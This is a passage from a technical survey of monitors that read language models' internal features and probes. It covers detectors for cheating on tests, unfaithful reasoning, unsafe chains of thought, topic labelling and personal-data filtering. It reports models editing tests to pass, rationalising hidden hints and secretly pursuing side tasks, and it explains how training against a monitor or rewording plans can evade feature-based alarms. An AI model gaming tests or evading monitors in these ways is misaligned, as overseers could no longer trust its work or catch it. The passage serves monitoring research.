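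Averaging over the turn looked worse here too. A group of probes that used averaged and last-token hidden states reached 0.831 halfway through, compared with 0.917 for the eight highest scores, though the two methods also used different layers.

The definition of cheating made an even larger difference. When the team counted only successful cheats as positive examples in training, the probe ranked attempted cheats above honest work in 65% of pairs where the tests were editable. When the team counted all attempts, the probe did so in 98%. A monitor trained with only successful cheats labelled as cheating can therefore learn to classify failed cheats as normal behaviour.

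At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 92% of shortcuts overall and 71% where the model could edit the tests. A simple classifier on the finished code and tests caught 75% overall, and combining it with several probes caught 99%. However, the prompts told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary". Without that permission, the probe at the same threshold flagged 0.1% of honest attempts when the tests were read-only and 3.0% when the model could edit them. It caught 73% of shortcuts in the read-only version, a figure based on only 37 cases, and 82% in the editable version.

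Jiang's team then used the probe's score as a penalty during training, which rewards a model for evading the monitor. The team did not test an SAE, so it is unknown whether sparse features would have caught these shortcuts as early or as often as the probe on raw hidden states did.

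## Sparse features in the reasoning traces of DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Software can already search this text for signs of cheating or harmful plans, so reading features as well is worthwhile only if they reveal signs that the text omits or shows only later.

Probes on raw activations suggest that both are possible. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, added hints to multiple-choice questions. Models sometimes switched to the hinted option and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. A probe that read the hidden states before the reasoning began predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole trace. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than the language model.

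In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in two large open models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly test recall, a probe could identify the model's final answer long before a text monitor could. Stopping the model early based on the probe cut token use on these questions by up to 80% with similar accuracy, but by at most 30% on difficult science questions, because more of the reasoning there was genuine.

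Both teams knew in advance what their probes should predict, so SAEs could still help with unsafe reasoning that nobody anticipated.

### Goodfire's dictionaries for DeepSeek R1

In 2025, Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two SAEs for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model. Goodfire trained one on a general set of reasoning problems and the other on mathematics. The features included one for backtracking, where the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Goodfire used a division feature to change the operation in "What is 1024 times 2?" and a feature for answering quickly to shorten R1's thinking about the meaning of life.

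Unlike steering in ordinary models, steering in R1 failed if it began at the first token of the reasoning. It worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that R1 treats this opening as part of the prompt. The distribution of active features also differed strongly between the prompt plus this opening, the rest of the reasoning, and the final answer. A monitor calibrated on final answers could therefore have a different false-positive rate on reasoning, and may need a separate threshold for each phase.

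R1 also responded unexpectedly to strong steering. As a concept is amplified in an ordinary model, the model fixates on it more and more until its text becomes incoherent. With some features, R1 first returned to its original behaviour and became incoherent only when Goodfire increased the steering further. Goodfire tentatively suggests that reasoning models can detect their own confusion and correct course. If so, suppressing a dishonesty feature after an alarm might not reliably stop the dishonesty. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically, and it published selected examples of features without measuring how often the backtracking feature is active when R1 backtracks.

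### Scoring features by their link to reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used a more systematic method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from R1's traces. They listed ten words and phrases that R1 uses much more often than ordinary worked solutions do: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They then scored each of 65,536 features by

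ReasonScore = (share near these words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the sum of all features' averages. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread across the ten words, from 0 if it is all near one word to 1 if it is equal for all ten.

H is meant to exclude features that respond to only one word, but it does this less well when the windows around different words overlap. In "But wait, let me check", the token "wait" falls into the windows of "but", "wait" and "let me". A feature that is active only on "wait", and only in this phrase, has an H of about log 3 / log 10 = 0.48, so it keeps about 60% of the first term instead of losing all of it.

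The team read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified the most promising ones and tested the model on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Amplified feature | AIME, % correct | MATH-500, % correct | GPQA, % correct | Thinking tokens, MATH-500 |
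|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 3,900 |
| 61104, uncertainty | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 3,600 |
| 4395, reflection | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 4,100 |
| 16778, self-correction | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 4,700 |
| 3942, shorter answers | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 3,400 |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that amplifying reasoning features lengthens the reasoning and improves the answers. But the largest gain, four more correct answers on the 30 AIME problems, came with slightly shorter reasoning. They also chose nine of the ten features they tested because those scored best on MATH-500, which inflates the gains on that benchmark. They compared steering with no steering, so we can't tell whether amplifying random features would sometimes help too.

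A comparison with the base model gives better evidence that the features register more than words. An SAE trained on the base model had none of the 46 features. When the team continued training it on the base model's activations on reasoning text, 4% appeared. With the reasoning model's activations on reasoning text, 51% to 60% appeared. If the features only registered words, one might expect more of them to appear when the base model processes the same text. However, the team counted a feature as present only if the SAE had a feature with a similar direction, and fine-tuning may have rotated the directions.

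### Why sparsity favours simple cues

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues, disputes the step from "active on reasoning text" to "tracks reasoning". It appeared in January 2026 and begins with a theoretical argument. Reasoning traces often share a stable cue, such as the word "wait", while everything else about them varies, because the same thought can take many forms. In the simplified model, the hidden state is

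h = a v + b g

where v is the direction of the cue and g is a random vector, with an average squared length of 1, that varies equally along m other directions. The SAE gets an ideal dictionary with one feature for each direction. The L1 penalty shrinks each coordinate by λ/2, as in the earlier toy case, and zeroes any that are smaller than that. The cue therefore keeps a − λ/2, however large m is. The other coordinates have a typical size of b/√m, which shrinks as m grows, until nearly all of them fall below λ/2. The expected share of their squared length that survives is at most

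√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the exact formula in the proof gives:

| Directions that share the varying part (m) | Varying part kept | Cue kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 64% |
| 25 | 15% | 64% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 64% |

A TopK dictionary has the same bias. If it keeps 10 features and the varying part is spread over 10,000 directions, the corresponding bound is about 2%.

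Unlike absorption, this effect occurs even with a perfect dictionary, which still loses most of what makes the text count as reasoning. But the argument assumes that reasoning is spread over many directions. If a model represents doubt along a single direction, an SAE can keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. Ma and colleagues treat the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

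### A feature for "wait" that looks like a feature for doubt

Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on the token "wait" and 0 on every other token.

| Text | Is the writer doubting a step? | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, 7 × 8 is 56, not 54." | Yes | 5 |
| "54 can't be right, so I'll redo the product." | Yes | 0 |
| "Most patients wait three weeks for a scan." | No | 5 |
| "The clinic opens at nine." | No | 0 |

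On these four texts, the feature is useless for detecting doubt. But if "wait" occurs in 60% of reasoning texts and 5% of other texts, the feature separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.78, well above the 0.6 threshold Ma's team set for candidates. All its strongest examples in reasoning traces show a model correcting itself, so a reviewer would probably label it "self-doubt".

Steering can change how a model reasons even if the feature detects only a word, so a steering effect doesn't confirm the feature's label. Amplifying the feature makes the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has just written "wait" tends to check its work. The words themselves affect the result. When Galichin's team banned the ten words and phrases on its list, the AIME score fell from 53.3% to 20.0%, but only to 48.6% when it banned random words.

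In normal traces, "wait" may still be a fair sign of doubt. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realisations almost exclusively in responses where their probe showed a large shift in the answer the model was heading for. But a text search can find "wait" without an SAE, and the word is not always a reliable sign. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing the most active features of a 7-billion-parameter R1 model made it write longer continuations with more remarks about its own thinking but less information.

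### A few tokens in ordinary text

Ma's team tested whether real candidates behave like the "wait" feature. They used 22 configurations: 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, six on further models, and two with other rules for ranking features. In each, they took up to 100 features that were more active on reasoning text than on web text. For each feature, they inserted three of the tokens on which it was most active, or one or two short phrases, into 500 web passages of 64 tokens. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, compared the feature's activation on the altered passages with its activation on 500 unaltered ones, and kept the strongest effect.

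In the main configurations, the insertions raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidate features by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. With 500 passages in each group, chance would rarely produce a rise of this size, even with eight attempts, but 0.2 is a small effect. The insertions had a large effect, of at least 0.8, on 23% to 66% of the features in the main configurations and on only 1% to 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

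The altered passages came much closer to real reasoning text by mean activation than by median. At one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting a few tokens into web text raised the candidate features' mean activation from 417 to 550, which closed 94% of the gap to reasoning text (558). The median rose from 26 to 69, which closed 36% of the gap to reasoning text (144).

The team also used Galichin's SAE for the distilled R1 model. There, 77% of the candidate features responded to inserted tokens on one dataset and 59% on the other. But the team selected these candidates by its own method, so the result does not directly refute the findings about the 46 features that Galichin's team chose by hand.

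### Counterexamples for the remaining features

The features that did not respond to inserted tokens might still have tracked reasoning. The team took up to 20 of them per configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro try to prove otherwise. Gemini saw each feature's strongest examples, guessed what it responded to and wrote two kinds of test:

- Text without reasoning that fitted the guess. It counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on real reasoning examples.
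- Paraphrases of the strongest reasoning examples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three of each. One feature was active on reasoning such as "I needed to describe how attention mechanisms address this" and on advice that hikers "first need to navigate the steep ridge". It was inactive when Gemini rewrote the reasoning without "to", "first" and "need". The feature evidently responded to a way of stating necessary steps, whether in reasoning or in hiking advice.

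None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Most took one or two rounds to examine, but three of the 153 features covered by the statistics reached the limit of ten.

The score of zero out of 248 is less decisive than it seems. A determined search could probably find three false positives and three false negatives for almost any detector, and the team did not run the same search against a linear probe. Some paraphrases also turned first-person reasoning into a short summary, for which a feature for active deliberation might correctly be inactive. The model was only reading text in these tests, so the results do not show what the features do while it solves a problem itself. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that one feature may mix a cue with real reasoning.

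Steering gave the opposite of Galichin's result. Amplifying the top three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B left the AIME score unchanged or lowered it, and cut GPQA from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Other work is more encouraging. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for features that can start reasoning when the prompt asks for a direct answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites steering experiments in which a few such features helped larger models nearly as much as a chain-of-thought prompt. But a monitor would need features that are active whenever a model reasons, and a feature that can start reasoning may not be.

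### Monitoring unsafe reasoning

The same bias could affect a monitor for unsafe reasoning. Suppose a company compares unsafe traces with safe ones, and "nobody will notice" is common in the unsafe traces. The comparison will select a feature for that phrase. The feature will then activate on harmless sentences such as "nobody will notice the typo, but I'll fix it" and miss deceptive plans that are worded differently. If training penalises suspicious phrases, the model may also stop using them.

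Even a feature that represents the meaning of a sentence may not be enough for a monitor to tell whether the reasoning is unsafe. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning traces by their role, such as overriding a refusal, breaking a harmful task into steps or acknowledging a risk. The sentence "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, and as "performative safety" if the model goes on to help. A monitor reading that sentence can distinguish the two only if the model already represents what it is about to do. Otherwise the monitor has to wait for the next sentences, and its warning comes later.

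Kakkar and colleagues found that both activation probes and language models reading the text became much less accurate as the labels became more fine-grained. Fine-tuning improved the results substantially. Their dataset contains only wholly or partly harmful traces, so it cannot be used to measure the false-positive rate on safe traces.

Monitors that read the written reasoning are an alternative to feature monitors. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) uses a separate language model to check each step while the reasoning model is still writing. This monitor identified the faulty step with up to 87% accuracy and rarely flagged correct reasoning. The paper defines "unsafe" reasoning as illogical, wasteful or manipulated, so the accuracy figure does not apply to detecting hidden harmful aims.

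### Sparse features and unfaithful reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used SAEs to test whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produces the answer. They had a model answer a question directly, then again after reasoning, and recorded the active features at the answer position both times. They removed the features common to both runs from the hidden state of the direct run and measured

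Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

The study treats a high Δp as evidence of faithful reasoning and a value near zero as a possible sign of rationalisation. Its experiments covered five models and four datasets and included controls that many studies of "deception" features lack.

| Features removed from the direct run | Effect on the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Shared features | Large drop |
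| As many random features, each active in only one of the runs | Almost none |
| As many random features active only in the direct run | Almost none |
| Features active only in the direct run, matched for the size of the change | Almost none |
| Shared features plus as many from the direct run only | Hardly more than the shared features alone |
| As many of the most active features in the direct run | Slightly more than the shared features |

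The shared features therefore matter for the answer, though simply taking the most active ones works slightly better. The amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted Δp. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A monitor that only checked whether the same features were active in both runs would predict Δp little better than chance.

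Inferring faithfulness from Δp is less secure. Suppose a hint in the prompt determines the answer in both runs, but the reasoning never mentions it. The two runs then share the features that represent the hint, and removing those features lowers the answer's probability. Δp is therefore high even though the reasoning omits the real cause. Wang and colleagues found that some features with a strong effect had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

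The method also cannot give an early warning, because it needs the finished reasoning and extra runs of the model. Its result varies by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The main results include no recall or false-positive rate. Measuring those would require traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful, such as Mirtaheri and Belkin's cases with hints.

### A checklist for a proposed safety feature

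These experiments suggest a set of tests for any feature proposed as an alarm. The important measures are how often the feature fails and whether a simpler detector fails less often. A single counterexample should not rule it out.

1. Choose the feature, layer and alarm threshold on one set of traces and test them on another. Match the safe and unsafe traces for topic, length and style.
2. Insert the feature's three strongest tokens, and then its strongest short phrases, into several hundred safe traces. Count how many cross the alarm threshold, as well as how far the average rises.
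3. Have a language model guess what the feature responds to and write harmless text that fits the guess. By Ma's standard, an activation above half the usual maximum is a false positive.
4. Have it rewrite unsafe traces in different words. An activation below 5% of the maximum is a clear miss, but a person should check that the rewritten trace is still unsafe.
5. Put a linear probe, a word search and some random features through the same tests.
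6. Run the feature on reasoning that the model writes itself, and record how long before the harmful step the alarm goes off.
7. Report recall at a fixed false-positive rate for whole responses, with ordinary traffic among the safe examples.
8. If the claim is that the feature drives the behaviour, remove it and compare the effect with that of removing random features of the same size. A feature that only needs to give a warning can skip this test.

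## A topic label for every generated token

Most of the monitors described so far give each response a single score, and their developers often trained them on text that another model had written. A runtime monitor has to score text that the model is still writing, and the property it looks for may begin or end partway through. In November 2026, two researchers at the company Mercity tested both conditions on a harmless task. Their system, TopicScope, which they describe in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, gives every token one of seven business topics, and the label can change in the middle of a response. (For the retailer Rakuten, Goodfire had already built a detector that labels single tokens as personal data.)

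TopicScope is meant for assistants with a narrow job, such as a billing assistant that should not give legal advice. A token-by-token safety monitor would need the same parts: a way to choose features, a detector that uses only the current and earlier tokens, and training text that resembles the model's output. Topics are a convenient test because people can easily tell whether a passage is about an invoice or a diagnosis.

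But this also means that we can learn little about deception from the results. A topic is visible in the text, whereas the two models that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied gave the same denial and only one was lying. A text classifier could do what TopicScope does, and the researchers did not compare their detectors with one.

### Data, features and detectors

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000 conversations, each with a prompt about one to four topics and an answer that covers them in order. The topics are enterprise documents, general news, customer service, law, finance, human resources and healthcare. The model marked where each topic begins and ends, and these marks determine each token's label. A detector could learn to rely on transition phrases such as "On a separate note", so a quarter of the conversations with several topics switch without one. The researchers trained the detectors on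 7,000 conversations and tested them on 1,500.

They ran each conversation through Gemma 3 1B or 4B, two small open models, and read the residual stream at the last ten layers. The SAEs came from the public collection that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe, with 16,384 features per layer. TopicScope keeps 150 features per layer, or 1,500 per token, and the researchers tried four ways of choosing them:

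- Summation keeps the features with the largest total activation over the training text.
- The F-statistic keeps those whose average activation differs most between topics, relative to how much it varies within a topic.
- Group lasso trains a linear probe on all the features, with a penalty that pushes it to drop most of them.
- Dynamic selection takes the 150 strongest features afresh at each token.

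Suppose one feature activates at 10 on almost every token, and another activates at 3 on financial text and 0 elsewhere. Summation ranks the first higher even though it carries no information about the topic, while the F-statistic ranks the second higher.

The chosen features go to one of three small detectors, each of which uses only the current and earlier tokens. A GRU updates a running summary at each token. A convolutional network in the ConvNeXt style reads the latest 379 tokens. A small Transformer can attend to all tokens so far, including the whole prompt.

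### From reading to writing

An engineer can train a detector on labelled text from any source and run it unchanged on text the model generates. This works because a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, whether the model processes them all at once in prefill or one at a time in decode. If Gemma writes "Your invoice is overdue" and later receives the same conversation as a prompt, the hidden states at those words are the same, apart from rounding.

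The text itself can still differ. Gemma's answers averaged about 1,240 tokens, compared with 820 for the training answers. A model may also represent its own writing differently from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that each of five chat models was more certain about the next token when it read its own answers than when it read another model's. In one model, when the chat format stayed the same and only the writer of the assistant's turns changed, the directions that represented uncertainty and surprise were almost at right angles between the two cases. A probe that relied on such directions could fail on text the model writes itself.

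Their experiments did not cover topics. The difference in certainty was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in models with about 70 billion. Gemma 3 1B and 4B are near the bottom of that range, so TopicScope's success on them is weak evidence that it would work on larger models.

Other probes have transferred similarly in larger models. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. A probe on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small did about as well when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other.

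Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on text from other models, then tested them on agents with up to hundreds of billions of parameters that were secretly pursuing a second task. In one set of tests, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. But the probe read the tokens of a question and a ready-made reply that the software inserted after each action. The question asked whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. The probe used information carried forward from the agent's text without scoring that text directly.

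### Accuracy on labelled text

The main score is macro-F1, the F1 for each topic averaged equally over the seven topics. On Gemma 3 4B, the results were:

| Input (macro-F1, %) | GRU | ConvNeXt | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| F-statistic | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Group lasso | 96.3 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| Dynamic selection | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 |
| Raw hidden states, no SAE | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 |

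On the 1B model, the SAE detectors scored 94.0 to 97.3 and the raw ones 95.9 to 96.7, so the SAE did not consistently improve accuracy. Kantamneni's team had found the same on many other datasets. The researchers trained each detector only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

A high macro-F1 doesn't guarantee that the label changes promptly when the topic does. The average answer has 820 tokens and 2.65 topics, so the topic changes only about 1.65 times. A detector that switched labels 15 tokens late at every change would mislabel about 25 tokens and still score about 97%. In safety monitoring, those 15 tokens could contain the harmful instruction. The paper doesn't report a separate score for the tokens around a change.

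### Labels on Gemma's own answers

The researchers then had Gemma answer 1,000 of the test prompts and ran the same detectors while it wrote. These answers had no token labels, so the team measured purity, the share of tokens that a detector labeled with a topic the prompt asked for. With every selection method except summation, purity was between 90% and 98% on both models.

This is encouraging, but it is easy to score well on purity. Random labels would score 57% on a prompt that asks about four of the seven topics. If a prompt asks about a bill and a diagnosis, a detector that swapped the two labels throughout would score 100%.

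The team also counted how often every requested topic got at least a tenth of the tokens. With the same three selection methods, this happened in 63% to 84% of Gemma's answers. With the summation detectors, it happened in 95% to 99% of the training model's answers to the same prompts. The researchers attribute most of the gap to Gemma, which they think skips topics when a prompt asks for several. That is plausible, but part of the gap can come from the detector. Replacing summation with a label-based rule raised the ConvNeXt figure on the 4B model from 34% to 81% with no change in Gemma's answers.

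Summation also shows that a small weakness on labelled text can grow when the model generates its own text. On the 4B model, the summation GRU was 5 points behind the dynamic one in macro-F1 on labelled text, but 25 points behind in purity on Gemma's answers (69% against 94%). The summation GRU depended heavily on a single layer. When the researchers set that layer's features to zero, the GRU's overlap score, a stricter relative of F1, fell by 32.5 points. The F-statistic GRU's score fell by only 1.2 points in the same test. An engineer could run this test before deployment, since it needs only the labelled text.

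### Edited answers and unfamiliar text

The team edited the test answers and scored them again to find out what the detectors relied on. The edits removed a topic, reordered the passages, or inserted jokes and small talk between topics. None lowered macro-F1 by more than 5 points. Swapping a passage for another on the same topic made no difference, which suggests that the detectors label passages by their content.

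The largest loss came from reordering the passages for the Transformer on the 1B model. In training, every answer had followed the order of the prompt, and the Transformer's input included the prompt, so it had probably learned to rely on that order. ConvNeXt's input mostly did not reach that far back, and it lost about 1 point. When the team removed a topic from the answer but left it in the prompt, the detectors assigned that topic to only 1% to 4% of tokens on average, so they were not just copying the prompt's list of topics, which would also have produced high purity.

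A more serious problem is that TopicScope has no label for "none of these", so it had to give the jokes a business topic, usually general news. For one GRU, the precision of the general news label fell from 84% to 61%. The 5-point limit covers only the original tokens, not the jokes.

A detector could still flag such text if it were less confident about it. The team measured how well confidence separated the original tokens from the inserted ones. With group lasso features, all the detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.80. With dynamic features, ConvNeXt scored 0.54 on the 1B model and 0.51 on the 4B model, which is close to guessing, although it was the most accurate SAE detector on ordinary test text for both models. A safety monitor trained on a fixed list of harms could likewise give an unfamiliar kind of harm a familiar, harmless label just as confidently, and measuring its accuracy on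 the listed classes would not reveal the problem.

The team did not test the raw-state detectors on these edits, so it is unknown whether the SAE makes a monitor more or less robust to them.

### The size of the monitor

The researchers' main argument for the SAE is that it keeps the detector small. Detectors that read a fixed selection of SAE features had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters on either model, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for those that read raw hidden states from the 4B model.

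The difference comes from the detector's first layer. A fixed selection gives that layer 1,500 numbers per token regardless of the language model's size, while ten raw hidden states from the 4B model give it 25,600. Judging by the parameter counts, the layer has 256 weights for each input number in ConvNeXt and the Transformer, and 768 in the GRU.

However, the SAE version also has to compute its 1,500 features, which takes one row of the encoder for each. Each row has as many weights as the hidden state has numbers, so the 4B model needs

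1,500 × 2,560 = 3.84 million

extra parameters, and the 1B model needs 1.73 million. That is far less than the 839 million in the ten complete SAEs for the 4B model, but it removes much of the advantage.

| Detector on Gemma 3 4B | SAE, detector alone | SAE, with encoder rows | Raw hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 2.1M | 5.9M | 20.7M |
| ConvNeXt | 3.6M | 7.4M | 9.7M |
| Transformer | 1.4M | 5.2M | 7.6M |

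The encoder rows also grow with the language model, even though the detector does not. With hidden states of 8,192 numbers, these rows would have 12.3 million parameters. The SAE version would still be smaller than a raw-state detector, whose first layer alone would have 21 million parameters, or 63 million in the GRU.

The saving is minor, because even the 20.7-million-parameter detector is only about 0.5% of the size of the model it monitors. A raw-state detector could probably also be smaller. Removing the most important layer from the raw detectors on the 4B model lowered overlap by only 0.4 to 4.4 points, so the layers seem to carry much of the same information. A Transformer detector on one raw layer, which the researchers did not test, would have about 1.7 million parameters and need no encoder rows.

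Dynamic selection has no size advantage. Different tokens use different features, so the detectors take about 54,000 numbers as input and have 14.9 to 42.5 million parameters. The software also needs the full encoders, because it has to score every feature to find the strongest 150 in each layer.

A larger dictionary might improve the fixed selection. The model card for these SAEs, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends dictionaries of about 64,000 or 256,000 features, but TopicScope used the 16,384-feature version. Keeping 150 features per layer from a larger dictionary would add no parameters to the monitor.

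The SAE version is also easier to inspect, since each input is a feature that a reviewer can look up. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the correct label. In each detector's most important layer, removing the ten features with the largest contributions always reduced overlap more than removing the ten with the smallest, by up to about 10 points. A reviewer could therefore find features that the detector uses, though the researchers did not test whether the features' labels were accurate.

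### Marking the truth token by token

Nobody has labeled the topics in Gemma's own answers, so TopicScope's accuracy at locating topic changes in generated text is unknown. Two other projects show how a team could produce these labels.

Obeso and colleagues had Claude search the web and mark each name, date or citation in a model's answers as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of the marked items agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Topic labels would probably be more accurate, because a judge can read the topic from the passage without looking anything up.

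*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used human annotators for a safety monitor. The monitor runs a separate safety model, Qwen3Guard, alongside the model that writes the answer, and reads the safety model's SAE features at each token. It needs only a safe or unsafe label for each whole example. It uses these labels to pick about 32 features that are more active in unsafe examples, then computes their weighted sum at each token and stops the answer when the sum crosses a threshold.

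The SAE-based monitor had an average F1 of 84.3% over three sets of responses, compared with 77.0% for the best monitor trained on token labels. Its whole lead came from one set, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8% against 63.7%. On the other two sets, the token-trained monitor scored about the same or higher. The main comparison does not include a probe trained with the same whole-example labels on the raw activations of the same safety model, so it does not show that the SAE was responsible for the gain.

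To check the timing, annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses. NExT-Guard's alarms had nearly the same distribution of positions as the starts of unsafe content, while two monitors trained on token labels tended to stop answers too early. But matching distributions don't guarantee correct timing in each response. If unsafe content began 20% of the way through one response and 80% of the way through another, a monitor that raised its alarms at 80% and 20%, respectively, would match the distribution perfectly but be wrong in both responses. A direct test would count the tokens between the first unsafe token and the alarm in each response. The same test would work for a change of topic.

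## Monitors in commercial service

In October 2025, the Japanese online retailer Rakuten began using SAE features to find personal data in messages to its AI agent. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, this was the first known use of SAEs as a guardrail in a company's language model. Three months later, Anthropic chose a probe on raw activations for its safeguards, and Goodfire did the same in 2026 when it built monitors for models that cheat.

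### Rakuten's detector of personal data

Customers write to Rakuten's agent in several languages, including English and Japanese, and some of their messages contain names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. Rakuten wanted to filter these out before any further processing. The detector had to be cheap to run because it would check every message. It also needed very high recall, since missing an address is worse than removing a harmless word.

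The companies ruled out training on real customers' personal data, so Goodfire trained the detector entirely on synthetic messages. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data and could not tell in advance how the synthetic messages would differ from real ones. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data.

The detector reads the hidden states of a separate, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes the same message alongside the model that answers the customer, an arrangement called a sidecar. At each token, the software takes the smaller model's hidden state after layer 12 and encodes it into 32,768 features. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then classifies the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

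This works for personal data because all the evidence is in the message. Its success, like TopicScope's success with topics, is therefore little evidence that SAE features can reveal a lie.

The software splits messages into chunks of at most 128 tokens, which overlap by 32. Hidden states tend to grow in magnitude as the context gets longer, so without this step a probe trained on short texts could misclassify long ones. The SAE selects features by comparing scores across a whole sequence, so a feature's activation at a name can depend on later words. This does no harm here because the message is already complete.

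### Results on real messages

Goodfire compared the SAE probe with probes on raw hidden states, attention probes, and DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that it fine-tuned for the task. It scored whole items of personal data in two ways. An exact match requires the detector to mark precisely the right tokens, while a partial match requires it to mark at least half of them as any kind of personal data. For example, marking six tokens of a ten-token address as a phone number counts as a partial match, although the other four would stay in the message.

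On real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than the raw probes and all the attention probes. The raw probes' performance also dropped far more from synthetic to real text. But DeBERTa equalled the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. For a company that needs only this detector, the fine-tuned DeBERTa looks like the better choice, and Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is sometimes the right tool. In favor of probes, it argues that an engineer can add more of them to a running sidecar with almost no overhead and without disturbing the existing ones. Retraining a fine-tuned model for a new task can damage its performance on the old one.

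Goodfire reported an F1 of 96% for the SAE probe. It found the probe comparable in accuracy to language-model judges, but about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1. Goodfire's customer-facing page on the project gives the range as 15 to 500 times. The raw probes are similarly cheap because they run on the same small sidecar.

When Goodfire prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data, F1 was only 51%. The hidden states therefore contained much information that the model did not use when prompted. However, the probe had training examples for this exact task and the prompted model did not, so the gap reflects both that training and access to the hidden states.

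An F1 of 96% also doesn't determine recall, which matters most to a company concerned mainly about missed addresses. Recall could be as low as 92.3% if precision were perfect, and the filter would then miss about one in 13 of the items it should catch. Recall could also be 100%, with precision at 92.3%.

### Why SAE features did better here

Goodfire had not expected the SAE probe to perform best, because Kantamneni's team and Google DeepMind had found no advantage for SAE probes. It offers four possible reasons for the result, some of which fit the other evidence better than others.

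Language is the most convincing explanation for the Rakuten result. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese, and on synthetic data the SAE probe beat the raw probe in Japanese and in mixed Japanese and English, but not in English alone. Most of the earlier comparisons used English text, so the Rakuten result conflicts with them less than it first appears to. The SAE's training text also included Japanese, so the SAE may have learned features that work in both languages. This is not guaranteed, since Kantamneni's "living room" feature was inactive in French.

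Another proposed reason is the size of the dictionary. Goodfire's main SAE had eight features for every number in the hidden state, while most earlier studies used 32. A larger dictionary may split a concept over more features, and a probe with little training data may then learn only some of them. But the SAE in the Japanese test also had 32 features per number, and its probe beat the raw one, so a small dictionary can't be the whole explanation. That test doesn't settle the question, though, because it used a different version of Llama and only synthetic data.

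Goodfire also suggests that classifying single tokens may suit SAEs better than classifying whole prompts. TopicScope counts against this because it also labels every token, and raw hidden states did about as well as SAEs there. The remaining suggestion is that the change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than those in earlier studies, but nobody has measured both on the same scale.

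The choice of classifier may matter as much as any of these. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees. It kept whichever did best for each kind of input, which was a random forest for the SAE features and XGBoost for the raw hidden states. Decision trees look at one number at a time, and this suits features much better than raw activations. Suppose a token belongs to a name whenever

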